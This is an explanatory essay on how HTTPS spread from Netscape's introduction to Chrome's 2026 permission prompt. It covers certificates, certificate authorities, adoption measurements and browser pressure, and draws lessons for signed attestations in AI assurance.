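# How web encryption became the default, and what it teaches AI assurance

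## Certificates, attestations and what it means to be the default

HTTPS fetches web pages over an encrypted connection to a server whose domain name the browser has authenticated. Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced it in the 1990s to protect payments and passwords, and most of the web did without it for two decades. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put the HTTPS share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks every user for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. HTTPS depends on the certificate, a small signed file that almost nobody looks at. AI has no comparable routine for signing and checking claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside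 scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Signed statements about where a model came from, how it did on a test or whether it is safe could narrow that gap if developers produced them routinely and somebody checked them, as happened with certificates on the web.

### One visit to one website

Suppose a visitor types library.example into a browser. Before any page appears, the browser and the library's server perform a handshake using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that puts the S in HTTPS. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current steps. The browser sends a random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The server picks a method and sends back its own half. Both sides use the two halves to compute the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper who saw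 both messages cannot do, and they encrypt everything they send after that.

So the encryption comes first. At this moment the browser has a private line to somebody, and no idea to whom.

The certificate settles that. It binds a domain name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. Each public key has a matching private key, which makes signatures that anyone with the public key can check. Certificates are public, and an impostor could copy the library's, so the server also has to sign the whole handshake up to that point with the matching private key, which the impostor doesn't have. A recording of an earlier handshake wouldn't help either, because the random number will be different. A last short code confirms that both sides hold the same keys and saw the same messages.

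Meanwhile, the browser examines the certificate. It compares the name of the site it requested with the names in the certificate, so a valid certificate for bank.example won't be accepted at library.example. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) is the standard for this step. The browser also checks that today falls between the certificate's start and end dates.

Then the browser follows the signatures upward. The key that signed the library's certificate has its own certificate, signed by another key, and after a link or two the chain reaches a root certificate. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so the signature is no evidence that anyone should trust it. The browser accepts the root certificate because the browser's maker has put it on a list called the root store, so trust at the top of the chain depends on a company's decision rather than on cryptography.

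### What the visitor now knows

If the checks succeed, the visitor has reached a server that holds the key for library.example, and nobody along the way can read what passes between them or alter it undetected. Rescorla says these properties should hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. TLS does not by itself hide how much data is flowing, and an observer may still see the name of the server, as Felt, Barnes and colleagues note in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*. HTTPS also doesn't protect against flaws in the site itself. If an attacker exploits one to plant a malicious script in the library's pages, the script reaches visitors over a valid HTTPS connection.

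The visitor still doesn't know whether the site is honest. A fraudster who registers library-fines.example can get a certificate for it about as easily as the library got its own. Let's Encrypt (2015), a nonprofit CA that was about to start giving certificates away, wrote that its kind of certificate ties a key to a domain and "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". The organisation disliked phishing sites, but doubted that issuing certificates was the right place to police them.

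The claim is this narrow because, in domain validation, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Typically it gives the applicant a random value and looks for that value on the website or in the domain's entry in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. Software can do the whole check. CAs have also emailed or phoned a domain's contacts, but the industry is retiring those methods under a rule change that took effect in January 2026 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2026).

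Domain validation has its own weaknesses. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Let's Encrypt* that an attacker who can reroute the CA's network traffic at the right moment may pass the test for somebody else's domain. Validation also requires a name with exactly one owner. Thompson and colleagues point out that 192.168.0.1 has no single owner for a CA to validate, because the address belongs to a different device on every home network.

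CAs also sell certificates that involve more checks than domain validation. For organisation validation, they verify the applicant's business registration documents, and for extended validation they investigate further. Aas and colleagues cite research finding that visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference. Chrome, Firefox and Safari had stopped displaying it or were about to, and browsers gave sites the same technical treatment whichever kind of certificate they had. By then, Let's Encrypt, which offers only domain validation, the most limited of the three checks, accounted for more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted CAs combined.

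### Who can do what

The library, as site owner, decides whether to get a certificate and whether to send visitors to the encrypted version of its site. But many site owners rent space from a hosting company instead of running their own server, and the company can turn on HTTPS for all its customers at once.

A certificate authority (CA) can issue or refuse a certificate, and can revoke one it has issued. CAs follow a common set of rules, the *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and makers of browsers and operating systems. CAs also record their certificates in public append-only logs, a system called Certificate Transparency, where anyone can look for certificates that should not have been issued.

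The browser maker has the most power. It runs a root programme, the process for deciding which CAs go into the root store and on what terms, and those terms can be stricter than the Forum's. For example, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits each CA owner to two root certificates from September 2027 and retires root keys after 15 years. It also gives CAs until March 2027 to make every type of website certificate they offer available through automation, preferably using the open protocol ACME. A CA that falls short risks removal from the store, and Google makes its decisions at its "sole discretion".

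Mozilla, which makes Firefox, runs a separate programme. CAs already submit to outside audits, but Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) finds that the standard audit reports reveal little about what the auditor examined. Under Mozilla's latest rules, CAs that serve websites will also have to obtain a detailed report for audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later. It must cover the controls in place, how the auditor tested them, the results and any deficiencies. A browser can verify the library's certificate automatically only because people have spent a good deal of time verifying the CA. The arrangement is practical because the millions of sites that CAs certify need only the automatic check, not an audit of their own.

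A browser maker's power extends to site owners who have broken no rule. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), dated 3 December, announces that Chrome will stop trusting CA keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027, as part of a move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. When a browser stops accepting a CA, or particular CA keys, this is called distrust. Any site whose certificate depends on a P-256 CA key has a little over three months to replace the certificate. After that, Chrome will show the site's visitors a full-page warning.

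Visitors have the least power of anyone. They can click through Chrome's warning about an unencrypted site, turn the warning off, or use another browser.

A lever is any means by which one party changes whether others adopt a practice, and several of these parties have one. The browser maker is also a gatekeeper because it stands between publishers and readers and can refuse, demote or warn about anything that arrives without the right signature.

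### Signed statements about an AI model

A certificate is a kind of attestation, a signed statement by an identified party about a specific thing, which others can check. Attestations can also be used in AI assurance, the work of producing evidence about an AI system for people outside its developer to rely on. Different kinds of attestation vary a great deal in what they require of the person relying on them. To show the differences, this section uses an invented case in which a company called Alder Labs releases a model, Heron 2, and a hospital wants to use it to summarise patients' notes.

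A **provenance attestation** concerns where a model or media file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Alder Labs signs this one: "The file with this fingerprint is Heron 2, as Alder Labs released it on 4 May." The fingerprint is a short number computed from the file, and changing the file even slightly produces a different one. The person who relies on the statement is the hospital's systems engineer, who downloaded the model from somebody else's website and wants to be sure that nobody tampered with it on the way. (Photographs and videos can already carry statements of this sort, called Content Credentials.)

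An **evaluation attestation** records a specific model's result on a specific test and the conditions under which it was tested. An independent laboratory, Marlow Testing, signs this statement: "On 11 May we gave the model with this fingerprint the 500 records in version 3 of the Discharge Summary Test, with these instructions and no internet access. It left out a prescribed drug from nine of its summaries." The hospital's purchasing manager relies on the attestation when comparing Heron 2 with a rival. The conditions are part of the claim because the model might have made far fewer or far more omissions with different instructions.

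A **safety attestation** goes furthest. An audit firm, Thorne & Pell, signs a statement that, as of 30 June, Heron 2 and Alder Labs' procedures for maintaining it meet the national standard for clinical AI. The hospital's insurer relies on this statement when deciding whether to cover the hospital for the model's mistakes. Somebody at Thorne & Pell had to judge whether the procedures were good enough, and a different auditor might have disagreed.

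In each case, the signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the statement is true. This is nearly enough for the engineer, who only has to recompute the fingerprint and compare it. She is in much the same position as the visitor to library.example, and her check has the same limit, because a model that Alder Labs built badly, or built to deceive, would also pass. The purchasing manager has to trust Marlow Testing or repeat the test. The insurer cannot repeat an audit without access to the inside of Alder Labs.

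The same conclusion from an auditor can deserve very different levels of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information, and they grade these audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on the company's word, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level matches the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. A developer may also change the model or the software around it at any time, so a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. Web certificates expire too, but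 the fact they certify, who controls a domain name, is far simpler to check again.

### Available, common, default, required

A protection is available when those who want it can get it, and common when a large share of people have it. It is the default when people get it without having to choose it and face friction if they don't have it. It is required when people have no option to go without it.

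Researchers who measure the web use "default" in a narrower sense that applies to individual sites. Felt and colleagues count a site as HTTPS "by default" if it redirects requests for its http address to the https one, so that a person who types only the site's name gets the encrypted version. A site that uses HTTPS only when a visitor requests it counts as available. When the team tested nearly a million sites in February 2017, 40 percent offered HTTPS but only 10 percent offered it by default, so most sites that had a certificate still left visitors to request the encrypted version.

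Redirecting visitors to HTTPS still leaves them at risk, because the first request is unencrypted and an attacker can intercept it before the redirect arrives. A site can remove most of this risk by instructing browsers to use only HTTPS on later visits, and the rest by getting onto a list built into the browser, which covers the first visit too. In that 2017 scan, 3 percent of sites had given the instruction and 0.3 percent were on the list.

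Chrome's 2026 change sets the default in the browser instead of leaving it to each site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older "Not Secure" label fell short: people overlook it, it never appears during a quick redirect, and it appears only after the exposure has happened. Chrome now tries HTTPS first and asks the visitor before falling back to an unencrypted public page, which it used to load without asking.

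That makes HTTPS fully the default for public sites, since using HTTP now creates friction for both visitors and site owners. HTTPS is still not required, because visitors can continue to an HTTP page anyway, and the default setting excludes private addresses such as a home router's settings page. Browsers do require HTTPS for certain features, such as service workers, which are background scripts that can let a site work offline.

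Alder Labs alone could make its provenance attestation available by publishing a signature and a tool to check it. If enough other developers did the same, signed models would be common. But even if nearly every model were signed, the engineer might never check a signature. For the check to become the default, the maker of the hospital's download software would have to build it in, so that it runs automatically and stops the download with a warning if a file is unsigned. A regulator or the hospital could then go further and forbid unsigned models.

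## How HTTPS spread from 1995 to 2026

A good account of how HTTPS spread has to explain both why most sites went without it for twenty years and why its use then rose steeply.

Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*, a wiki page that cites sources for most of its entries, and from Kaufman's *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018), a personal account by a Google employee.

| Date | Event |
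|---|---|
| 1994–1995 | Netscape creates HTTPS and sells server software that supports it |
| 1995–2008 | Sites use HTTPS mainly for payments, banking and logins |
| July 2008 | Gmail offers HTTPS for the whole session as an option |
| January 2010 | Gmail makes it the default |
| October 2010 | Firesheep, a free tool, lets anyone hijack accounts over open Wi-Fi |
| January–March 2011 | Facebook and Twitter offer HTTPS as an option |
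| February 2012 | Twitter makes it the default for logged-in users |
| November 2012 | Facebook starts to make it the default, finishing in mid-2013 |
| June 2013 | Edward Snowden discloses mass surveillance by the US government |
| August–September 2013 | Wikipedia encrypts pages for logged-in users; Google encrypts all searches |
| January 2014 | Yahoo Mail makes HTTPS the default; YouTube begins to move |
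| August–September 2014 | Google announces a small ranking boost for HTTPS sites; Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many other sites, starts turning on HTTPS for all its customers |
| June 2015 | Wikipedia starts moving all readers to HTTPS; the White House orders federal sites to follow |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public |
| Late 2016 | HTTPS passes half of page loads in Chrome and Firefox |
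| January 2017 | Chrome labels HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not Secure" |
| July 2018 | Chrome extends the label to all HTTP pages |
| About 2020 | Growth in Chrome levels off |
| October 2026 | Google announces that Chrome now asks all users before opening a public HTTP site |

### Payments and passwords

In 1995, Netscape charged $1,495 for an entry-level server and $5,000 for one that could take credit card numbers securely. For about a decade, most people treated HTTPS as a product for online shops. Kaufman quotes advice from 2005 that people could use message boards that didn't encrypt logins, as long as they used a different password from the one for their bank.

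Around the same time, some banks made logging in less secure. Three of the five largest in the US put login forms on unencrypted home pages. The forms sent passwords over HTTPS, but an attacker on the network could alter the page before the customer typed anything. Bank of America said it wanted its home page to load as fast as possible. In 2008, Google also cited speed as its reason for encrypting only Gmail's login page unless a user requested more encryption.

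Google changed Gmail's default to HTTPS in January 2010. *Case Study #1*, a history by the US think tank New America, attributes the change mainly to hacking attacks from China, but also to years of pressure from privacy advocates. It adds that computers had become fast enough that most users would not notice a delay from encryption.

### The large sites and the 2013 disclosures

Encrypting only the login left accounts exposed. After a user logged in, the browser identified them to the site with a cookie, a short piece of text that it sent unencrypted with every request. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could copy the cookie and take over the account. Firesheep let them do this in a few clicks, and Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated it at his local coffee shop. GitHub, where programmers share code, had reserved full-session encryption for paying customers, but it gave HTTPS to everyone within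 weeks of Firesheep's release. Facebook and Twitter offered it as an option a few months later.

These companies had engineers who could do the work, and a very public demonstration had shown them what would happen if they didn't. They were not responding to browser warnings, a ranking boost or free automatic certificates.

Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents in 2013 that revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The NSA had also tapped the private links between large companies' data centres. Some companies had begun encrypting by default before the leaks. Twitter had changed its default more than a year earlier, and Microsoft had done so for Outlook.com in July 2012. Facebook had started in November 2012, eight months before the announcement that Kaufman presents as part of a scramble after the leaks. New America is therefore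 wrong to say "all" when it argues that the resulting loss of confidence among foreign customers "forced all of Google's competitors to follow suit". According to Aas and colleagues, two groups had also begun separate work on what became Let's Encrypt in 2012, and they joined forces in May 2013, the month before the first disclosures.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in August 2013 that it would speed up its work on HTTPS because an NSA program called XKeyscore appeared to target its sites. Logged-in users got HTTPS that month, but everyone else waited until 2015 because the foundation's systems could not yet handle HTTPS by default.

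The disclosures may have mattered most for sites that had nothing obvious to protect. Kaufman's impression is that technical people had thought HTTPS was for purchases and accounts, and that afterwards many more of them wanted it for everything, including news and blogs. That seems plausible but is hard to test, because the main page-load records begin in 2014 or later. One before-and-after comparison, by the network equipment company Sandvine, appears in Tresorit's *Encrypted Web Traffic More Than Doubles After NSA Revelations*. The encrypted share of peak-hour traffic rose from 1.47 to 6.10 percent in Europe, but only from 2.29 to 3.8 percent in North America. A few big companies could have produced rises of that size by themselves.

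The early growth of HTTPS traffic depended heavily on those companies. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), which uses network traces from 2013 to 2016, shows HTTPS traffic rising during 2014 as YouTube moved to it. By June 2016, a great deal of traffic was encrypted, although only about 13 percent of domains used HTTPS at all. Google and Facebook carried about 65 percent of all HTTPS traffic.

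### How much of the web used HTTPS?

Estimates of HTTPS adoption depend on what is measured. Felt and colleagues compared several measures in February 2017. To measure adoption from the user's side, they used telemetry from Chrome and Firefox, which is the usage data that browsers send to their makers. Chrome's data covered billions of page loads because Chrome collected it unless users opted out. Firefox's data came from the 0.7 percent of users who had opted in. To measure adoption by websites, the team scanned servers. They also examined traffic on a network link in Japan.

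The paper illustrates the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, who each search Google for "cats" and read the first nine results. Google uses HTTPS and the nine other sites don't. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so she loads Google only once, and HTTPS makes up 10 percent of her page loads. Bob visits the same sites in a single window and uses the back button to return to Google between results. Google reloads each time, so HTTPS makes up 50 percent of his page loads.

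Measuring time removes this difference. If each of them spends 90 seconds in total on Google and a minute on each of the nine other sites, HTTPS accounts for about 14 percent of the time for both. Counting sites instead gives 10 percent for both, because one site in ten uses HTTPS.

Measurements of real users' browsing showed equally large gaps. Among Americans using Chrome on Windows, HTTPS accounted for 63 percent of page loads but 76 percent of the time spent looking at pages. The page-load figure rose to 77 percent when the team counted navigation within a page, such as clicking through Facebook profiles without a full reload. Scans of sites gave lower numbers. Of 100 popular non-Google sites that Google tracks, 54 percent offered HTTPS and 44 percent redirected visitors to it. In the scan of nearly a million sites, 40 percent offered HTTPS and 10 percent redirected visitors to it.

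Even the choice of list affects the results. In another ranking of the top 100 sites, 87 percent offered HTTPS but only 23 percent used it by default. Twenty of the 100 were national versions of Google, which failed the test for default HTTPS because they first redirected visitors to another unencrypted address.

New America reports that HTTPS rose from 13 percent of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016, but the two figures may use different measures. Felt and colleagues cite a 2014 study of home internet users in which HTTPS carried 13.8 percent of the data downloaded but 44.3 percent of connections. New America's 2016 figure looks like the one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave for page loads at the end of that year. If so, much of the apparent fourfold rise comes from switching measures. A year later, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's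 *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS*, EFF dated the halfway point to February 2017, this time for internet traffic.

Counting certificates is also a poor way to measure HTTPS use. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) reports that only 54 percent of domains with Let's Encrypt certificates were using them. The HTTPS share of page loads can change even if no site adds or drops HTTPS. Felt and colleagues found that it fell at weekends, probably because sites for work and school used HTTPS more than sites for leisure.

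### The climb and the plateau

Despite these problems, every measure the team tracked over time was rising. On the list of 100 popular sites, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent in one year. The team predicted that top sites would move almost entirely to HTTPS within 18 months, but that less popular sites would need five more years unless some tool, hosting service or campaign brought a breakthrough. The forecast for top sites was slightly optimistic. The BBC finished its move in June 2018, but ESPN still hadn't made HTTPS the default in April 2019.

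By the end of 2017, 66 percent of page loads in Firefox used HTTPS, according to EFF. In Chrome, the share had reached 72 to 95 percent by 2019, depending on the operating system, which was about double its 2015 level. It levelled off at 95 percent or more around 2020.

Firefox's long-run series ends lower, at just over 80 percent in late 2024. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (2025), Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla explain that the old way of collecting the data undercounted HTTPS. They added new measurements and collected a month of data from over 140 million users in early 2025. About 92 percent of page loads used HTTPS, 5.5 percent went to local addresses, and 2.4 percent used ordinary HTTP.

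More than two-thirds of the remaining unencrypted loads in Firefox were local. Google found much the same in Chrome. Thompson and colleagues report that excluding private sites raised the HTTPS share from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows. Android and Mac exceeded 99 percent. The plateau in overall HTTPS use therefore understates how widely public sites use encryption.

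HTTPS use still varies by country. HTTPS accounted for 96.8 percent of Firefox page loads in North America, but an average of 72.2 percent in ten of the world's least developed countries and barely half in Sudan. Japan and South Korea were far behind in 2017, when HTTPS made up little more than a third of page loads for the typical Firefox user there. By 2025 both countries were above 90 percent.

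In 2026, Chrome began asking users for permission before their first visit to an HTTP site. It doesn't ask again unless they stay away from the site for at least two weeks. The change was tolerable because HTTPS adoption was already high. In 2015, the same prompt would have interrupted people all day. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early figures from Google showing that nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week.

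### Why the causes are hard to separate

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of any single measure on the spread of HTTPS. Google's ranking boost, the US government's order, Let's Encrypt and Chrome's first warnings all arrived between August 2014 and January 2017. Kerschbaumer and colleagues find that HTTPS use in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019, when all of these were in effect. They list several possible causes but decline to say which "made the difference".

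The date a site adopted HTTPS is limited evidence of why it did so. Chrome's developers announced in December 2014 that they intended to warn users about HTTP sites, two years before the first label appeared, so a site could have moved in anticipation of the warnings. Other sites took years to finish moving. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, completed its move in May 2017 after four years of work, so it counts towards the steep rise even though its decision seems to date from around 2013.

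Browser warnings may have led sites to adopt HTTPS, but widespread HTTPS also made it practical for browsers to warn. Thompson and colleagues say this about the 2026 change. Kaufman likewise describes browsers starting to push hard for HTTPS once certificates had become easy to get.

Comparisons between sites are the nearest thing to evidence on what caused HTTPS to spread. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned a million sites in August 2017 and found HTTPS on 60 percent of the top 10,000 but 45 percent of the rest. Among the less popular sites, HTTPS was more common where certificates were free and the hosting company set it up automatically. A site's age made little difference. These are correlations, though, and owners who already wanted HTTPS may have chosen hosts that made it easy.

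Before its 2026 change, Google ran an experiment in which it turned the new warnings on for a small percentage of Chrome users and measured how many warnings they saw. This kind of experiment can't measure how site owners react, because each site gets visitors with and without the warning. To measure owners' reactions, Google would have had to choose sites at random and show the warnings only for those sites.

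### A rule for when a site switches

Without a trial, it's still possible to work out which sites a lever ought to affect. A simple rule is that a site switches when

benefit + penalty avoided > cost.

The benefit is what the site's owner gains from HTTPS, such as readers' trust or access to browser features that require it. The penalty is what the owner would lose by staying with HTTP, such as visitors scared off by a warning. The cost includes certificates, labour and anything that breaks in the move.

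An invented hiking club has a small website in 2015. Aas and colleagues put the average price of a one-year certificate from the five largest CAs at $178, and cite research in which installing one often took over an hour. If a volunteer spends two hours a year on the whole job and values an hour at $40, the total cost is $258 a year. The $60 value that the club places on its members' privacy is made up, as are the other amounts in the table.

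| Situation | Benefit | Penalty avoided | Cost | Does the club switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levers | $60 | $0 | $258 | No |
| Ranking boost | $110 | $0 | $258 | No |
| Browser warning | $60 | $150 | $258 | No |
| Ranking boost and browser warning | $110 | $150 | $258 | Yes, just |
| Free automatic certificate | $60 | $0 | $10 | Yes |

The ranking boost and the warning would persuade the club to adopt HTTPS only if combined, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the decision each one caused. The free certificate would be enough without either. But if the club placed no value on privacy, even a free certificate would leave it $10 short, and adding a mild warning would then be enough to persuade it.

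If a newspaper has to spend $200,000 on staff time to fix old articles and advertising for HTTPS, it will need a larger incentive than saving $178 on a certificate, whether a benefit or a penalty. This is one reason to expect that the big sites, which account for most page loads, switched for different reasons than the small sites that make up most of the web by number.

The remaining levers fit the same rule. Firesheep raised the penalty for sites with user accounts. The 2013 disclosures raised the benefit for companies worried about their reputation abroad and for owners who came to care more about their readers' privacy. A government order makes the penalty so large for the sites it covers that little else matters. Policing CAs has a less direct effect. It raises the benefit by making certificates more trustworthy, but it burdens customers of a CA that browsers stop accepting.

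HTTPS can have drawbacks and benefits that aren't financial. China blocked the Chinese Wikipedia in May 2015, shortly before the site's full move to HTTPS, probably because encryption would hide which article a person was reading. Censors could then no longer block single pages. Yet a Harvard study, reported by Silicon UK, found less censorship of Wikipedia worldwide in June 2016 than before the switch.

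The rule also assumes that owners work out whether switching is worthwhile, and many don't. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining HTTP traffic and found that for many of them, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Owners may also not count much of the benefit, since it goes to their visitors. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* attributes the long delay to technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives". A hosting company that turns on HTTPS for everyone avoids both problems, even for customers who have never heard of HTTPS.

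## The case that browser pressure did it

Browser makers control much of the penalty a site faces for staying on HTTP. Nearly every visitor arrives through a browser, and a few companies decide what those browsers display, so one new version of Chrome can make unencrypted sites worldwide look worse within weeks. Jeff Moss, who founded the Black Hat security conference, said at its 2018 meeting that there were "maybe 20 companies in the world" that could improve security for everyone. According to Dark Reading's *Google Engineering Lead on Lessons Learned From Chrome's HTTPS Push*, he added that any improvement Google makes affects us all.

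Visitors bear most of the risk of an unencrypted site, so its owner may see no reason to encrypt it, even if certificates are free. A browser warning gives the owner a reason. In *Say “yes” to HTTPS*, Schechter (2017), writing as Chrome's security product manager, said the "Not secure" label was meant both to inform visitors and to motivate the site's owner. Google also worked to make switching easier. Schechter's conference talk *Inside "MOAR TLS"* (2017) described an internal project that looked for the main obstacles to HTTPS and tackled them one by one.

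### What a browser can do to an insecure site

The most visible form of browser pressure is a label in the address bar, which Chrome introduced in stages. *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, sets out those stages and the original proposal. The table adds the later permission prompt and, where Google gave a figure, the HTTPS share of Chrome traffic on Android. The traffic figures come from Schechter, Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*, and Thompson and colleagues.

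| Date and version | What Chrome does | HTTPS share on Android |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 (56) | Labels HTTP pages "Not secure" if they have a password field or the user fills in a card number | 42% at the announcement in September 2016 |
| October 2017 (62) | Adds pages where the user types anything, and all HTTP pages in Incognito mode | 64% |
| July 2018 (68) | Labels all HTTP pages | 76% |
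| September 2018 (69) | Drops the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages | – |
| October 2018 (70) | Turns the label red when the user types on an HTTP page | – |
| 2022 | Offers a setting that asks before opening an HTTP site | – |
| April 2026 (147) | Turns the setting on for over a billion users of Enhanced Safe Browsing, for public sites only | – |
| September 2026 (154) | Turns it on for everyone, for public sites only | Over 99% of visits to public sites, in 2025 |

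The October 2017 step applied even to sites where visitors could type only in a search box. *World Wide Web moves to HTTPS*, a notice from the University of Oxford's website platform, Oxford Mosaic, told site owners that every Mosaic site has a search box.

Browsers also withhold features from pages that arrive over HTTP. If a page asks for the visitor's location, for example, the browser refuses unless the page came over a secure connection. Developers call a page that meets this condition a secure context. Chrome began applying the rule to location in version 50, in 2016, and mobiForge, a site for mobile developers, told its readers to get HTTPS or "say goodbye to geolocation". According to DigiCert, a CA that sells certificates, more than ten Chrome features required HTTPS by early 2018, and Mozilla had announced that all new Firefox features would too. This penalty is severe for a taxi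 company whose booking page needs to find its customers, but it doesn't affect a hiking club that only publishes a list of walks.

An HTTPS page that loads some of its parts over HTTP has what is called mixed content. It can still be unsafe, because an attacker who alters an unencrypted script can take over the whole page. Kerschbaumer and colleagues explain that the major browsers now block unencrypted scripts and embedded frames on HTTPS pages, and fetch images, audio and video over HTTPS instead. This protects visitors but makes switching harder for sites. A newspaper that moved to HTTPS could lose the adverts of any supplier that hadn't. Google therefore added a check to Lighthouse, its free tool for developers, that lists what a site loads over HTTP and which of those items are ready for HTTPS (Google, *A secure web is here to stay*, 2018).

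Blocking mixed content even kept some sites on HTTP. For example, a router manufacturer's public set-up page might need to send requests to the customer's home router, which has no trusted certificate. Chrome would block those requests if the page used HTTPS, so the manufacturer would leave the page on HTTP. Thompson and colleagues say Chrome now lets an HTTPS page reach local devices if the user gives permission.

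HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a site instruct browsers to use only HTTPS. The server includes a line in its response that sets how many seconds the browser should remember the instruction, and can extend it to all the site's subdomains. Until the time runs out, the browser changes every http link to the site into an https one before it sends anything. Browsers ignore the instruction if it arrives over HTTP, where an attacker could have tampered with it. Only the browser's built-in list, the preload list, protects a first visit. It had slightly over 106,000 entries in early 2025.

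HSTS makes the move to HTTPS hard to undo, because a site that went back to HTTP would be unreachable from every browser that remembered the instruction. But it puts no pressure on owners who ignore it, as many did. When it became an internet standard in 2012, Slashdot's *HTTP Strict Transport Security Becomes Internet Standard* noted that adoption was low beyond some high-profile sites. Google has applied HSTS to entire top-level domains it runs, such as .dev, so anyone who registers a name there needs HTTPS from the first day.

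Automatic upgrades need no instruction from the site. The browser tries HTTPS first, even if the link says http, and returns to HTTP if the attempt fails. In the Firefox data that Kerschbaumer and colleagues collected in early 2025, 90.4 percent of page loads started as HTTPS. Upgrades of all kinds converted another 1.7 percent, and 2.4 percent, excluding local addresses, stayed on HTTP. Upgrades therefore encrypted about two-fifths of the public page loads that would otherwise have used HTTP. HSTS accounted for 62 percent of these upgrades. Firefox's own upgrade feature, which by default covered only private windows and addresses entered in the address bar, accounted for 30 percent. An attacker can defeat Firefox's feature by blocking the encrypted attempt, because the browser then returns to HTTP without warning the user.

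With the permission prompt, Chrome no longer opens unencrypted sites silently. If a reader clicks an old http link to a local newspaper whose server doesn't support HTTPS, Chrome warns that an attacker could see or change the traffic, and lets the reader continue or go back. The prompt has been on by default since Chrome 154, which Google released on 22 September 2026, according to *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026), a report on the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. Google announced a month later that the change had reached all users.

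Google had offered this as an option since 2022, but few people turn on options like this. Only about two million Firefox users turned on a similar mode, and about a third of them turned it off again. Kerschbaumer and colleagues conclude that people need security built in, because most won't adjust the settings themselves.

### Marking what is missing

For two decades, browsers showed a padlock on HTTPS pages and nothing unusual on HTTP pages. In December 2014, Palmer, a Google engineer, posted to several public mailing lists the Chrome security team's proposal to reverse this. The team argued that people generally don't notice when a sign is missing, yet the only case in which browsers were certain not to warn them was HTTP, which offers no security. An expired certificate would frighten visitors away from an HTTPS site, while a site that had never tried HTTPS looked normal. Owners who were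 unsure they could manage certificates therefore had a reason to avoid HTTPS.

The proposal described a distant future in which secure sites would be so common that browsers could mark only the insecure ones. Chrome took a large step in that direction in September 2018, when it stopped labeling secure sites with the word "Secure". Schechter (2018) wrote in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that users should expect the web to be safe by default and be warned only when there is a problem. Removing the label had another advantage, because some visitors took such signs to mean that a site was honest.

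The change matters for site owners as well as visitors. An owner who did nothing used to miss out on a small reward, but now their site looks worse each time Chrome tightens the rules, even though nothing on the site has changed.

A warning that something is missing is informative only if that thing is rarely missing. In 2014, a "Not secure" label would have appeared on most web pages, and people would soon have learned to ignore it.

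### Raising the pressure as HTTP became rare

Google knew of this danger. *Moving towards a more secure web* (Google, 2016), which announced the first label, cites studies showing that users stop noticing warnings they see too often. Böck (2018), in *Chrome will mark HTTP pages as not secure*, gives this as the reason Google couldn't label every HTTP page at once.

In 2016, roughly half of the pages people opened on desktop computers used HTTP. A browser that asked permission before opening each of them would have interrupted someone who visited 300 public pages a week about 150 times. If only 2 percent of pages use HTTP, the same person would be interrupted six times a week, and less often if the browser doesn't ask again about sites the person visits regularly.

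The 2014 proposal included tentative thresholds. Browsers would mark HTTP as "dubious" once more than 65 percent of use was secure and as non-secure at 75 percent. At 85 percent, they would stop marking HTTPS. The team was open to other numbers and other ways of measuring use. When Chrome labelled all HTTP pages in July 2018, HTTPS made up 76 percent of traffic on Android and 85 percent on ChromeOS, so the timing was close to the proposal.

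The first label came well before HTTPS reached 65 percent, but it covered only pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Google kept warnings rare both by waiting for HTTP use to shrink and by choosing a small category of pages. It also made the warnings more severe as HTTP use fell. Schechter wrote in 2018 that HTTP use had been "too high" for a strong red warning on every HTTP page, and even in 2018 Chrome showed red only when somebody typed on one.

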